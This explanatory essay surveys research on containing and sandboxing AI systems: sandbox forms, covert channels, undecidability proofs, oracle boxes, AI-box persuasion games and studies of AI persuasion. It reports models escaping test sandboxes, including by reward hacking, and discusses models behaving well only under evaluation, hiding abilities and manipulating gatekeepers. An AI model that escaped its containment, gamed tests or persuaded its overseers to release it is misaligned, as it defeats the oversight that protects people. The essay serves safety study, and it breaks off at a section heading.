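# Has Research on Containing and Sandboxing AI Systems Made Progress?

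## What it means to contain an AI system

Containment, in AI safety, means any arrangement that limits what an AI system can reach or affect, whatever the system tries to do. Older names for it are "boxing" and "confinement". Researchers have proposed such arrangements for decades, and whether their work had made progress became a public question in 2026. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models, during a test of their hacking skills, had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On July 30 its competitor Anthropic reported three cases in which its Claude models had entered real computer systems. Anthropic explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that a misconfigured test environment had connected the models to the internet, and later added that their instructions had described a simulation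 with no internet access.

### Agents and sandboxes

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools, such as a command line or a browser, and let it take many steps by itself to finish a task. The model writes an action, such as a command to delete a file. An ordinary program carries it out and returns the result, and the model then writes the next action. The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes* starts from the fact that a coding agent runs commands on the machine as well as suggesting text, so its errors affect real files.

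That can go wrong even when nobody intends harm. In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They describe a hypothetical agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and switches off security updates because updates force restarts. They advise giving agents only low-risk tasks for now and putting "risk containment over efficiency gains".

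The usual precaution is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which a program, or an agent's actions, can run without affecting anything outside. It works because a program needs the operating system for everything except pure computation, including opening files, using devices and contacting other machines. A sandbox checks the program's requests to the operating system against a policy, or fulfills them using an isolated copy of the resources. In *Application Sandboxing*, a set of university course notes, Krzyzanowski (2020) warns that sandboxing "seems deceptively simple" and cites the Java programming language's sandbox, which had more than twenty years of bugs.

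Agents add a difficulty of their own because testers cannot tell in advance which tools a model will need, how well it will use them, or whether it will pursue goals that nobody gave it. Engineers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explain this problem in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*. UK AISI released a set of free sandboxing tools in August 2025. In their design, the model and the testing software run outside the sandbox, and the software sends in the commands that the model requests. Only the agent's actions happen inside the sandbox, whereas early writers on AI boxes mostly pictured the whole AI inside.

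### From permission rules to air gaps

Five forms of containment are in common use. They can be ranked only roughly from weak to strong because they guard different things. UK AISI separates three axes of isolation: which tools the model may use, how well the sandbox protects its host machine, and what the model can contact over the network. A sandbox that protects its host well but has an open internet connection may allow more harm than a weaker sandbox with no connection.

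With permission rules, the agent must ask a person before it changes a file, runs a command or opens a connection. In principle this blocks whatever the person refuses, but the requests interrupt people constantly, and after a while they stop reading them. *How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 account by Anthropic's engineers, reported that users of the company's programming agent, Claude Code, approved roughly 93% of requests. Most of what a programming agent asks for is harmless, so that figure alone does not prove carelessness. But Anthropic also saw attention fall as requests piled up. Experienced users approved requests automatically about twice as often as new users, though they also stepped in more often once the agent was working. Anthropic responded by having the operating system enforce fixed rules: the agent may read files, may write only inside the project folder,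 and has no network access by default. This firmer boundary was also more convenient for users, because it reduced requests by 84%.

A container is a light sandbox whose programs share the kernel, the core of the host's operating system, with everything else on the machine. It gives them their own files and network address and separates them from other programs. It starts quickly and uses few computing resources. *Isolation Levels*, a manual from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, warns that code which takes over a kernel "controls everything that runs on it". Engineers can reduce this risk with a hardened container, in which a substitute kernel handles the programs' requests so that they do not reach the real one directly. Anthropic runs code for its chat assistant this way, on its own servers, and discards the files after each session. The assistant can do little damage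 there, but it has no lasting workspace and no access to the user's own files.

A virtual machine is heavier than a container because it imitates a whole computer, with its own operating system. An agent that takes over the kernel inside still has to break out of the virtual machine. But METR warns its researchers that some browsers and older programs will not run in its virtual machines, and that a large one can take minutes to start for the first time. In the most tightly controlled ones, the system has to record each program start before it can proceed, which cut a simple loop on half a processor from about 410 starts a second to about 35. Jobs that need a graphics processor, the kind of chip most AI work depends on, cannot use METR's hardened sandboxes and have to run in an ordinary container. Anthropic found that the isolation that contained its agent also kept customers' security software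 from seeing what the agent did.

Egress control limits which outside addresses a sandboxed system may contact. It blocks the system from sending out stolen data or fetching unapproved software, even when an attacker has completely fooled the model. METR's sandboxes start with no internet access, and researchers can then allow all of it or only the sites a task needs. Allowing only certain sites is safer but easier to get wrong, because a forgotten site causes a failed connection in the middle of a run. Controlling what an approved address lets through is harder. Anthropic came to regard every function available at an approved address as something it had given the agent. Some tools also bypass the rules entirely because they run on the model provider's computers, so METR tells its staff to treat a provider's web search as network access, regardless of what the sandbox forbids.

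The strictest form of containment is an air gap, which means the computer has no network connection to the outside world. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, once audited nuclear plants, which often use air gaps. She told Booth (2026), in the TIME magazine report *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" by comparison, and that OpenAI's test environment had never been truly sealed because the models could reach a service for downloading software. An air gap rules out most of what people want agents to do, such as answering email or booking travel. Even with an air gap, information can escape through covert channels, which are things never meant to carry it, such as the time a reply takes or the radio noise of a working processor. The person who reads the output, whom writers on the subject call the gatekeeper, could also release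 the AI or act for it.

In practice, engineers combine these forms so that the failure of one does not cause harm, an approach known as defence in depth. When UK AISI tests whether agents can escape from containers, for instance, it places each container inside a hardened virtual machine. METR describes the remaining gap in its manual: "Isolation bounds where the agent can go, not what it does." An agent with legitimate access to a customer database can wreck it without leaving the sandbox, so METR advises pairing isolation with a person who reviews actions live during high-risk runs.

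### Three purposes that people confuse

Arguments about containment often go wrong because the two sides have different jobs in mind for it.

For most companies, containment means protecting users from an agent's mistakes and from hostile text it reads. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email, web page or file, and an agent that reads them may obey as though its user had given the order. The six agencies give the example of a phishing email that gets an agent to download malicious software. The agent in such a case isn't malicious, and the user mainly needs to limit the damage. A fixed boundary works well here because it holds regardless of who is at fault. Anthropic's engineers point out that if a password never enters the sandbox, no careless user, inventive model or attacker can get it out.

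A sandbox for testing dangerous abilities has to hold a system that is attacking software on instruction. Evaluators who want to know whether a model can break into computers tell it to try, and they commonly switch off the safeguards that would make it refuse. UK AISI wrote in 2025 that its main worry was still accidental damage to infrastructure, though it was running more and more tests in which agents were told to break out. An agent may also break out without being told to, through reward hacking, in which it gets a high score in an unintended way, such as by finding the answer key. OpenAI's account of the July incident fits this pattern. The company wrote that its models were fixed on solving the test and went looking for the solutions.

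The oldest and hardest job of containment is to hold an AI system that works against its developers. Alignment means making a system want, or reliably do, what its developers and users intend, and this kind of containment has to work even when alignment fails. A misaligned system might behave well whenever it suspected a test, hide its abilities, or persuade its gatekeeper to help it. The six agencies warn that agents may change their behaviour under evaluation. When UK AISI released its toolkit, it said it was still researching defences against models that attack their own sandboxes.

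A fall in permission requests is therefore no evidence that a sandbox could hold a determined adversary. Companies would still have reason to keep a coding assistant away from their passwords even if someone proved that no sandbox could hold a superintelligence. But the two jobs overlap. Anthropic reports that Claude models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to finish a task, with no attacker involved and no sign of ill will. Its engineers think that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions, including ways nobody thought to forbid. If they are right, boundaries that companies designed for error-prone agents will have to withstand the kind of workarounds that people used to expect only from hostile ones.

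### From the confinement problem to agent sandboxes

The problem is older than the debate about AI. Lampson (1973), a computer scientist at Xerox, asked in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* how to run a program so that it cannot leak the information it handles. He had in mind a customer who needs a service but does not trust it with private data. In the 2000s, a small group of writers on future AI considered a version in which the program was smarter than the people guarding it. The Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, an encyclopedia entry on a site for alignment researchers, divides their debate into two challenges: keeping the AI from acting on the world, and keeping it from persuading someone to let it out. Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, tested the second in 2002 by playing the AI in two text conversations. Academic papers followed between 2010 and 2017. Stuart Armstrong,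 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom studied the Oracle AI, a proposed AI that can act only by answering questions. Roman Yampolskiy wrote on how to make confinement leakproof, and Paul Christiano wrote on boxes built from encryption. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) looked for measures cheap enough that developers would adopt them.

None of these authors had an AI that needed containing. By 2025 companies were running agents on real machines, and containment had become routine engineering. METR, Apollo Research and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation adopted UK AISI's sandboxes for their own tests. In March 2026 UK AISI introduced a standard test of whether agents can break out of a sandbox. The access that companies gave agents was growing just as fast. Giving Claude enough access to take down one of Anthropic's internal services was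 routine by May 2026, when the company's engineers wrote that they would have rejected the idea outright a year earlier.

### Four tests of progress

Whether this history amounts to progress depends on how progress is measured. One measure is whether researchers understand the problem better than they did, including which guarantees are possible and where failures tend to begin. Theorems contribute to this understanding, as do simple distinctions such as UK AISI's three axes.

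The test for containment tools is whether a working team can set up a sandbox, get its job done, and leave the protection on when a deadline is close. Developers will not use a design that removes most of an AI's value, however sound it is, which is why Babcock and colleagues graded measures as light, medium or heavy by the burden they put on developers. OpenAI was responding to an emergency when it accepted stricter controls after July "at the cost of research velocity".

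Even good containment tools may fall behind, because a sandbox that held last year's model may not hold this year's. UK AISI's March 2026 study, *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, found that leading models could reliably escape badly configured containers when told to try. None succeeded in the hardest cases, but success rose with model size and the amount of computing the model could use. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models had broken out of sandboxes before, and that the company tries to patch the holes but cannot foresee everything a creative AI might do. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, favours stronger containment, and also wants people to prepare for the possibility that best practice won't be enough.

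The last test is whether containment has prevented harm in practice. Successes go unreported because nothing happens when a sandbox works, and the public learns of failures mostly when a company chooses to report them. Booth notes that laws in California and New York require developers to disclose an incident only if it could kill or badly hurt over 50 people, or cause property losses above $1 billion, so OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose what happened in July. The published incidents therefore set only a minimum for the number of failures, and they don't show how many accidents sandboxes have prevented.

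## What theory says about perfect and partial containment

The theory of containment began with Lampson's problem of a customer who had to give private data to an untrusted program. The program could leak the data to its owner, usually without leaving any sign, whereas wrong answers would at least give the customer evidence for a complaint.

Lampson required confinement to hold for any program, but he did not require every program to keep working under it. It was acceptable for a program to get stuck if it tried to leak information. His method therefore does not depend on predicting what a program will do, and much of the later dispute about AI is about whether containment needs such predictions.

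### Covert channels

Some of the leaks Lampson listed are obvious, such as writing data to a file that the owner can open later. Others use things the system has to provide. The owner must receive a bill, for instance, so a program can encode a few bits in the amount. In Lampson's own example of a covert channel, a program varies how heavily it uses the machine, and a second program running alongside reads the message from the changes in speed.

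Suppose a contained program can send each reply slightly early or slightly late, and someone outside can tell the difference. Each reply then carries one bit besides its visible content. Ten replies a second carry 864,000 bits a day, or about 108 kilobytes, enough for some 18,000 words of English. Noise lowers this rate but doesn't close the channel. If the listener misreads one delay in ten, the program can add redundancy to its message and still send up to about 5.3 bits a second reliably. Lampson pointed out that some encoding will work as long as the program has any effect on the machine, however small.

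Whether 108 kilobytes a day is a lot depends on the size of the secret. At this rate, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in 26 seconds. *Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) puts the size of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, at about 175 gigabytes, which would take more than 4,400 years to leak. Turchin suggests deliberately making an AI's program large relative to the capacity of the connections around it, though he admits that an AI might compress itself. A covert channel also needs a listener who knows the code. Lampson's listener was the program's dishonest owner. A contained AI would need an accomplice or another program outside to make use of the leaked bits.

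Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, in which the program may not call any other program. He rejected it as impractical, because even an innocent request to the operating system can leak information. In his workable version, the program keeps nothing from one call to the next, so it cannot collect data and pass them on later. Any program it calls must be trustworthy or confined as well. The customer sets the bill and the timing in advance, and the operating system makes the program match them, if necessary by slowing it down or adding pointless disk activity.

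In the example above, the operating system could hold every reply until a fixed moment. The delays would then carry no information, but every reply would take as long as the slowest one. It could instead release at most one reply a second, on the second. Each second, a listener would learn only whether a reply had come, so the channel would shrink to one bit a second, or 10.8 kilobytes a day. Lampson recommended this kind of cap to customers who could accept some leakage. Steven Lipner answered him in 1975. According to Purdue University's lecture slides, he concluded that engineers can close the ordinary channels with little overhead, but that closing the covert ones reduces performance unreasonably.

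Lampson also doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. A careful engineer can therefore guarantee a maximum rate of leakage, in bits per second, only for the channels that have been identified. This is less than perfect confinement, but it is better than having no figure, and the limit applies to hostile programs as well as careless ones.

### Why no procedure can judge every program

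Nearly fifty years later, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) drew headlines with a much bleaker result in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They asked whether a control system could determine in advance whether a superintelligent machine was about to do harm. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm to humans and, importantly, allows it to act otherwise.

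Their argument rests on the halting problem. Some programs finish and others run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can take any program, with any input, and always answer correctly which it will be. If there were such a procedure, a programmer could write a program that applies it to its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction. Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm detector would solve the halting problem, in these steps:

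1. Suppose there is a checker, Harm(R, D). For any program R and any input D, it always finishes and correctly reports whether running R on D will harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I whose halting is in doubt.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, with two instructions: run T on I, and then do something that harms people. T only computes, so it harms nobody by itself. The harmful instruction runs if T finishes, and never runs if T does not.
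4. Apply the checker to HaltHarm. The answer is "harmful" exactly when T halts on I.
5. The checker has now settled the halting problem for every T and every I. Turing proved that nothing can do that, so the checker cannot exist.

To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program, that the state of the world can supply it with any input, and that it can harm people. Judging such a machine would then require judging every possible program.

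The proof is correct. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, traces its core to a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice showed that no general procedure can decide whether what a program does has a given property, as long as some programs have that property and others lack it. Harming people is one such property, and so is computing prime numbers.

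### What the proof leaves open

Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, but developers only have to judge particular ones. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers have even verified that an operating system correctly implements its specification.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate how hard containment is with the busy beaver, the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops. In 2021 the case of five-state programs was still unsettled because nobody had managed to analyze about forty of them. A group of online collaborators settled it in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. The general problem remains unsolvable, and the effort needed grows without limit as programs get larger, but people were still able to solve a hard particular case.

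CSER goes further and argues that developers could design an AI so that it does not run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this argument and answered that a machine useful against epidemics, poverty or climate change could not work under such limits. That is a judgement about usefulness, which the theorem does not support. Still, current commercial products fit their assumption better than CSER's hope, since coding agents routinely write and run new programs. CSER also concedes that an AI whose behaviour is predictable in principle may be far too complex to predict in practice.

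The theorem also rules out only a checker that decides every case correctly, with no false alarms and no misses. It does not rule out a checker that may answer "don't know", or one that blocks everything it cannot prove safe. Blocking everything would never let harm through, and it fails the definition only because a containable machine must be free to act when it is harmless. A cautious developer might accept many false alarms in return for very few misses.

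*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes a cautious scheme of this kind. A second program, the judge, checks each output before release, and if it rejects the output, the system returns a harmless stock answer. The method works for any model that is sure to finish, which an operator can guarantee by stopping the model after a fixed number of steps. It avoids testing the model on every possible input, which would be infeasible because even inputs of 300 bits, under forty characters of text, give about 2 × 10^90 cases. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that writing the judge is the main difficulty. Their guarantee also covers only one output at a time. An agent calls its model repeatedly, and judging each output separately does not ensure that the whole series leads to a safe result, or even that it ends. They propose a counter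 that forces the whole agent to stop.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that a guarantee for one finite system does not carry over to its successors. He agrees that a single fixed system can be checked in principle, though doing so is often infeasible. But by applying Rice's theorem to the act of rewriting, he proves that if a system can rewrite its own code, no general procedure can tell in advance whether the next version will still be safe. He concludes that every form of containment requires giving up the system's freedom to change, a quick verdict, an exact guarantee or, in the case of physical boxing, the system's influence on the world.

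Developers can choose which of these to give up, however. They can freeze a model, test it, and test it again after each change, which takes time and leaves some uncertainty. A simpler result in Gumbau Mezquita's paper is more troubling for them. For any checker that looks at a finite set of behaviours, someone could construct a system that behaves well on exactly that set and badly everywhere else. He does not suggest that such a system would arise by accident, but a misaligned system that could recognise its tests could similarly behave well only during them. Finding out how often real models can recognise their tests requires experiments.

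Physical isolation doesn't require judging the program, and the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues relies on such isolation. In step 3, running T harms nobody because, they write, a Turing machine "is isolated from the external world". If isolated programs could hurt people, the reduction would fail. A sealed machine that never affects anything outside is therefore consistent with the theorem. The theorem becomes an obstacle when the machine's owners want a perfect rule for deciding which of its actions to let out.

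The 2016 preprint of *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, called containment impossible in principle. The 2021 abstract limits this claim to "total containment", and a new passage allows that approximate methods might leave only "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". Most engineers would accept such a rate, but the theorem provides no method for reaching it and no way to determine a given checker's error rate. Alfonseca and colleagues note that people run billions of programs on their phones without any proof of safety, but they doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

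### Narrowing what comes out

If nobody can judge every possible action, developers can reduce the number of actions an AI can take. An Oracle AI can only answer questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed ways of controlling such a system and found considerable challenges even in this narrow form. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, gives the main objection, which is that people can fall into traps, give in to manipulation, or come to depend on the oracle. The paper replies that oracles are "still strictly safer than general AIs" and allow many further precautions.

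That reply holds if everything else stays equal, because removing a system's other means of acting can only reduce what it can do when it is put to the same use. But boxing an oracle may also lead people to trust it more, and to ask it questions they would never have asked a system they feared.

An AI that can write free text has many ways to manipulate its operators, so Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, proposed a stricter protocol for communicating with a confined AI. Its levels of confinement range from no output at all, through a single yes or no and a choice from a list, to open conversation. At the strict end, operators ask only safe questions, which have two answers that look equally likely beforehand and which people could answer correctly without help. The AI's answer is a single bit, which leaves no room for a hidden message. For example, a scientist might have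 two candidate cures for cancer, each of which will take three years to test, and ask the AI which to test first. A good choice saves three years, and a bad one leaves the scientist no worse off than an unlucky guess.

But a long series of harmless questions can still give the AI a large influence on the outcome, since twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one item out of more than a million. The rule also excludes most of what people would want from a superintelligence, namely answers they could not have found themselves, so the people in charge would be under constant pressure to relax it. In *The AI containment problem*, a popular version of the argument, Yampolskiy calls long-term secure confinement unlikely and hopes only that his protocol will give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution. Even a temporary measure has to last until something better exists, and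 nobody can say how long that will be.

### Encrypting the computation

Paul Christiano's 2010 post on cryptographic boxes proposes a direct defense against covert channels. The Alignment Forum's entry on containment lists encryption among its strategies and refers readers to the post. A cryptographic box uses fully homomorphic encryption, a method of computing with encrypted data without decrypting them first. This method is usually used to protect a customer's data from the computer that processes them, but here it protects the computer, and everyone near it, from the program inside the box.

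An operator encrypts the AI and its input with a secret key and stores the key somewhere else. The host computer runs the encrypted program and handles only encrypted numbers. It carries out the same operations in the same order whatever those numbers mean, so the AI's hidden calculations cannot change the machine's timing or load. An eavesdropper with a complete record of the host's activity would learn nothing without the key. At the end, the key holder decrypts only the agreed output. Nothing on the host shows whether the hidden program has finished, so the operator has to fix the number of steps in advance, much as Melo and colleagues do for other reasons.

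Encrypted computation is orders of magnitude slower than ordinary computation, which is a problem because modern AI already strains the supply of computing power. The method also doesn't protect against a harmful answer, since somebody eventually decrypts and reads it. Supporters can reply that encrypted computing keeps getting faster, and that a checking program could run inside the box. If the AI's task were to prove a theorem, the checker would test the proof while it was still encrypted and replace a faulty one with a blank, so the key holder would see only valid proofs.

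The reply works for tasks that a machine can check. It helps little with an agent, because an agent needs to act and see the result many times an hour, and somebody would have to decrypt each step. Of these proposals, the cryptographic box comes closest to closing Lampson's covert channels completely, but it causes the loss of performance that Lipner predicted.

### Restricting what goes in

Developers could also limit what the AI learns. A system that has never learned that people exist has no basis for planning to deceive them. Under the STEM AI proposal, developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, with no information about humans. A stricter version would allow only data that would be equally likely in a universe with different physical laws and different inventors. Some writers propose developing the AI inside a simulated world. The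 Alignment Forum's entry describes the simulation as a layer between the AI and reality, where any unfriendly intentions would show up first.

Signals can leak into a box as well as out of it. To prevent this, developers would remove the clock, the network connection and any source of random numbers, so that the program runs identically every time and gets no information about the outside from the machine. They could do this easily, but filtering the training material is much harder, because the choice of problems, and even their format, is evidence about whoever set them. A capable system might infer a good deal about human technology and psychology from a collection of engineering exercises.

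More valuable tasks also tend to require more knowledge of the world. Pure mathematics requires almost none, but cancer research takes a great deal of chemistry and biology, and designing faster chips requires knowing how existing factories operate. Defenders of containment answer that an AI can know all about tumours without knowing anything about persuasion, so it would still be useful but lack the most worrying skill. They add that a simulated world lets developers watch how a system behaves before they trust it with anything real.

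This second benefit depends on the system not suspecting that it is in a simulation, and good behaviour in an invented world may not carry over to the real one. These proposals are also hard to apply to today's language models, which learn mainly from human writing and so start out with the knowledge the proposals would withhold. A developer who adopted the idea now would have to give up the most successful method of building AI while competitors kept using it.

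### Useful answers act through people

Each of these proposals becomes safer as it becomes less useful. A sealed machine with no output is harmless, but nobody has a reason to build one. Once people act on what it produces, the machine affects the world through them, even without a network connection. Persuading a gatekeeper to release it is only the most direct route. If an oracle designs a drug that a company makes and doctors prescribe, millions of patients could take it while the oracle remains in its box. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the opposite extreme with a drawing in which complete containment leads people to forgo the benefits of AI. They also cite Yampolskiy's view that an AI should never leave its box.

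The dilemma is less severe where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Anyone can multiply two numbers to confirm a factorisation, and a simple program can check a long formal proof. The AI then has little freedom left, since it can choose only among correct answers. A drug is harder to check, because trials reveal its effects slowly and incompletely and might miss a harm that appears after ten years. Advice on politics or business strategy is harder still, because nobody can rerun events to see how another choice would have turned out.

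Turchin suggests a way to get more value from few answers. Instead of asking a powerful oracle for a drug, people could ask it once for the code of a narrow AI that searches for drugs, and then use only the narrow AI. This helps if people can inspect the narrow AI. If they can't, its code is an unchecked answer too, and more dangerous than the drug because it will keep producing results for years.

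### Layers that catch some failures

Turchin does not expect any single barrier to hold. He collected more than fifty ideas for containing AI and arranged them in four levels, modeled on the safety layers of a nuclear power station. The first level, at the core, is safe design, as in a reactor that physically cannot sustain a runaway reaction. The second is monitors that look for dangerous changes and shut the system down. The third is isolation from the outside world, which corresponds to the reactor's concrete building. The fourth, a last resort, is measures to stop an AI that has already escaped. Turchin notes that Chernobyl lacked a containment building and several other layers.

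Turchin's monitors watch mainly for what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the treacherous turn, the moment when an AI begins to work against its owners. Turchin argues that an AI cannot hide its thoughts until it has decided to hide them, so the decision itself must be visible, perhaps for only a thousandth of a second. The argument holds only if observers can read the AI's reasoning, and he grants that the inner workings of most neural networks are opaque. It also assumes that the turn is a distinct event. A system that drifted into concealment through training might never have a visible thought about hiding.

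If each of four layers of containment fails one time in ten, and the failures are independent, all four fail together one time in 10,000. But a shared password, or a mistaken assumption by the people who designed the layers, could defeat all of them at once. If the chance of such a common weakness is one in a hundred, the total risk is slightly more than one in a hundred, about a hundred times higher. An AI may also search for gaps in its containment, which uranium does not do. Turchin himself reports a related objection by Yudkowsky, that a sufficiently capable agent may get through every stage or find a way around them all.

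Turchin would therefore limit how often people use a powerful AI. If each use has a one in 10,000 chance of ending in disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster is about 90% after 1,000 uses, 37% after 10,000, and less than one in 20,000 after 100,000. An oracle that experts consult a few times a week might stay within such a limit for years. If each step counts as a use, an agent that takes 100 steps per task would reach 100,000 uses in its first 1,000 tasks.

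He thinks layers could give a relatively high probability of containing an AI of roughly human ability, but would probably not hold a superintelligence, and that containment will fail in the long run. The layers are meant to catch some failures early and keep a dangerous system from growing more capable. This is a weaker aim than perfect containment, and none of the impossibility theorems rules it out.

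They do not support it either, because the failure rates in these sums are illustrative rather than measured. Mathematicians can prove that no perfect judge of programs exists, or that a given channel carries at most a certain number of bits, but each proof holds only for the system its author described. A proof about an isolated Turing machine does not cover a real computer that its operators have connected to the internet by mistake, as happened in Anthropic's tests in 2026. People have to build and attack a real barrier to learn how often it fails.

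## Experiments on whether people can be persuaded to release an AI

The human gatekeeper is one barrier that could be tested long before anyone had an AI to contain, because a person can play the AI. In *AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) announced the first two attempts to a mailing list and described the argument that had led to them. One side proposes sealing an AI in hardware that has only a text connection to its programmers. The other side answers that an AI much smarter than a person would talk someone into releasing it. The first side insists that a person can always say no. Yudkowsky turned this disagreement into a bet in which he would play the AI in a private chat for at least two hours and pay the gatekeeper $10 if he was still in the box at the end.

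### The AI-box games

Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July, raising the payment to $20 for the second game. Both released him. The players had agreed only on a two-hour minimum and secrecy, so he later wrote a protocol for future games.

Under the protocol, the gatekeeper has to keep talking to the AI for the full time but may resist by any means, including bad logic, flat refusal and stepping out of character. The AI player may lie, threaten and promise anything inside the story, but may not offer the other player anything real. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper deliberately releases the AI, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words doesn't count, nor does handing over a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape. The AI player also controls the facts of the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player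 can declare that it has arrived and decide the result of any test the gatekeeper runs on it.

A real AI could win in ways that the game rules out, such as by trickery or by persuading someone other than the gatekeeper, like a night janitor with a phone. But it would have to produce any cure it promised, and a real gatekeeper could sleep on the decision or ask a colleague. In the game, if the gatekeeper wants a week to think, a player can write that the week has passed and continue the conversation.

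People later offered Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could talk them into releasing him. He played three more games on these terms, winning the first and losing the next two, then stopped because he disliked how he behaved when he was losing. In total, he was released in three of five games. Some readers concluded that people resist persuasion once they have something to lose, because he won both games played for small sums but only one of the three played for large sums. They may be right, but if money made no difference, there would still be a 30% chance that both losses fell among the three high-stakes games.

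Justin Corwin played the AI in 26 games. According to LessWrong Wiki's *AI boxing*, he approached his gatekeepers himself and set no time limit, whereas Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had come to him. Corwin's gatekeepers were therefore less likely to be enthusiasts trying to prove a point, though a conversation with no fixed end may also wear people down. The entry reports that both men often persuaded their gatekeepers to release them, but not always, and gives no exact count for Corwin. Other people have since played the game with mixed results. In *AI Box Experiment Update #3*, Tuxedage describes playing two more games against the highest bidders to test whether an earlier win had come from skill or luck, and losing both.

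### What a human playing an AI can prove

Yudkowsky's opponents had said that no words could make them open the box, but a handful of games is enough to cast doubt on that. If each gatekeeper had only a 1% chance of giving in, three or more releases would occur in about one of every 100,000 five-game series. If the players reported honestly, some people who were confident they could resist gave in to another human within hours. An AI more persuasive than Yudkowsky would presumably do at least as well.

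A company can't use the games to estimate how often its own gatekeepers would fail. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". His policy after the first two games was to play only people who advocated boxing and could not imagine being persuaded, and the later gatekeepers were curious people with money to spare. The 2023 essay *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* argues that such people make bad guards, because they take strange scenarios seriously and are unusually willing to change their minds when they hear a good argument. Prison guards seldom free prisoners, even ones who are smarter than they are, and the essay argues that Yudkowsky probably couldn't talk his way out of a real jail in an afternoon.

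One reader replied beneath the essay that a prisoner has little to offer a guard, who would run an enormous risk by freeing one. An AI could offer far more. Another reader pointed out that a person who released a dangerous AI might also face arrest, and that the game removes this risk because the AI player can declare that nothing will happen to the gatekeeper. This second problem seems more serious, because opening an imaginary box harms nobody, and a gatekeeper might do it to make a better story or to get the public to worry about AI.

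The protocol forbids appeals to the real world, but outsiders cannot check whether players comply, because the players may reveal only the outcome. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy because people who read a transcript would say they would never have fallen for it. He has a point, because an argument that works on one person may look feeble to everyone else. But secrecy also hides any flaws in the games and leaves future gatekeepers without transcripts to learn from. As a partial remedy, the programmer Hal Finney suggested that outsiders question the gatekeeper in public before the game, so they could judge how committed the gatekeeper was to keeping the AI contained.

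### Measured persuasion by real models

Researchers can now measure how well actual AI systems persuade people, though they have tested this on politics and charity rather than on releasing an AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with several kinds of human persuader. Participants in the main experiments rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person without knowing which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

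The AI systems moved opinions about 13 points further than a chat on a neutral subject did, compared with 4.7 points for ordinary online workers and 7.2 for the winners of a persuasion tournament. Elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

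In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more than those who had chatted about a neutral topic. Professional fundraisers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the amount given by less than 7 pence.

A gatekeeper would probably be harder to persuade than these participants. The participants had no training or duty to resist, and changing their minds cost them at most a pound. A gatekeeper would know that the other party was an AI with a possible interest in getting out. Moving someone 13 points on a policy question is also a much smaller change than getting them to break a rule they have sworn to keep.

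Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. People were about as likely to feel that their partner had made things up whether few or many of its claims were false. A gatekeeper who has to judge technical claims about an AI's safety may do no better. The AI systems also had only a few minutes with each person, while a gatekeeper might talk to the same system every day. The effect of repeated conversations is still unknown.

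The effects faded. Most participants in the policy experiments who answered again did so about ten months later, when the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. This fading matters for political opinion, but a brief change of mind could be enough for a contained AI to get out, because releasing it might take only a minute and be impossible to undo.

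### Covert persuasion over eight weeks

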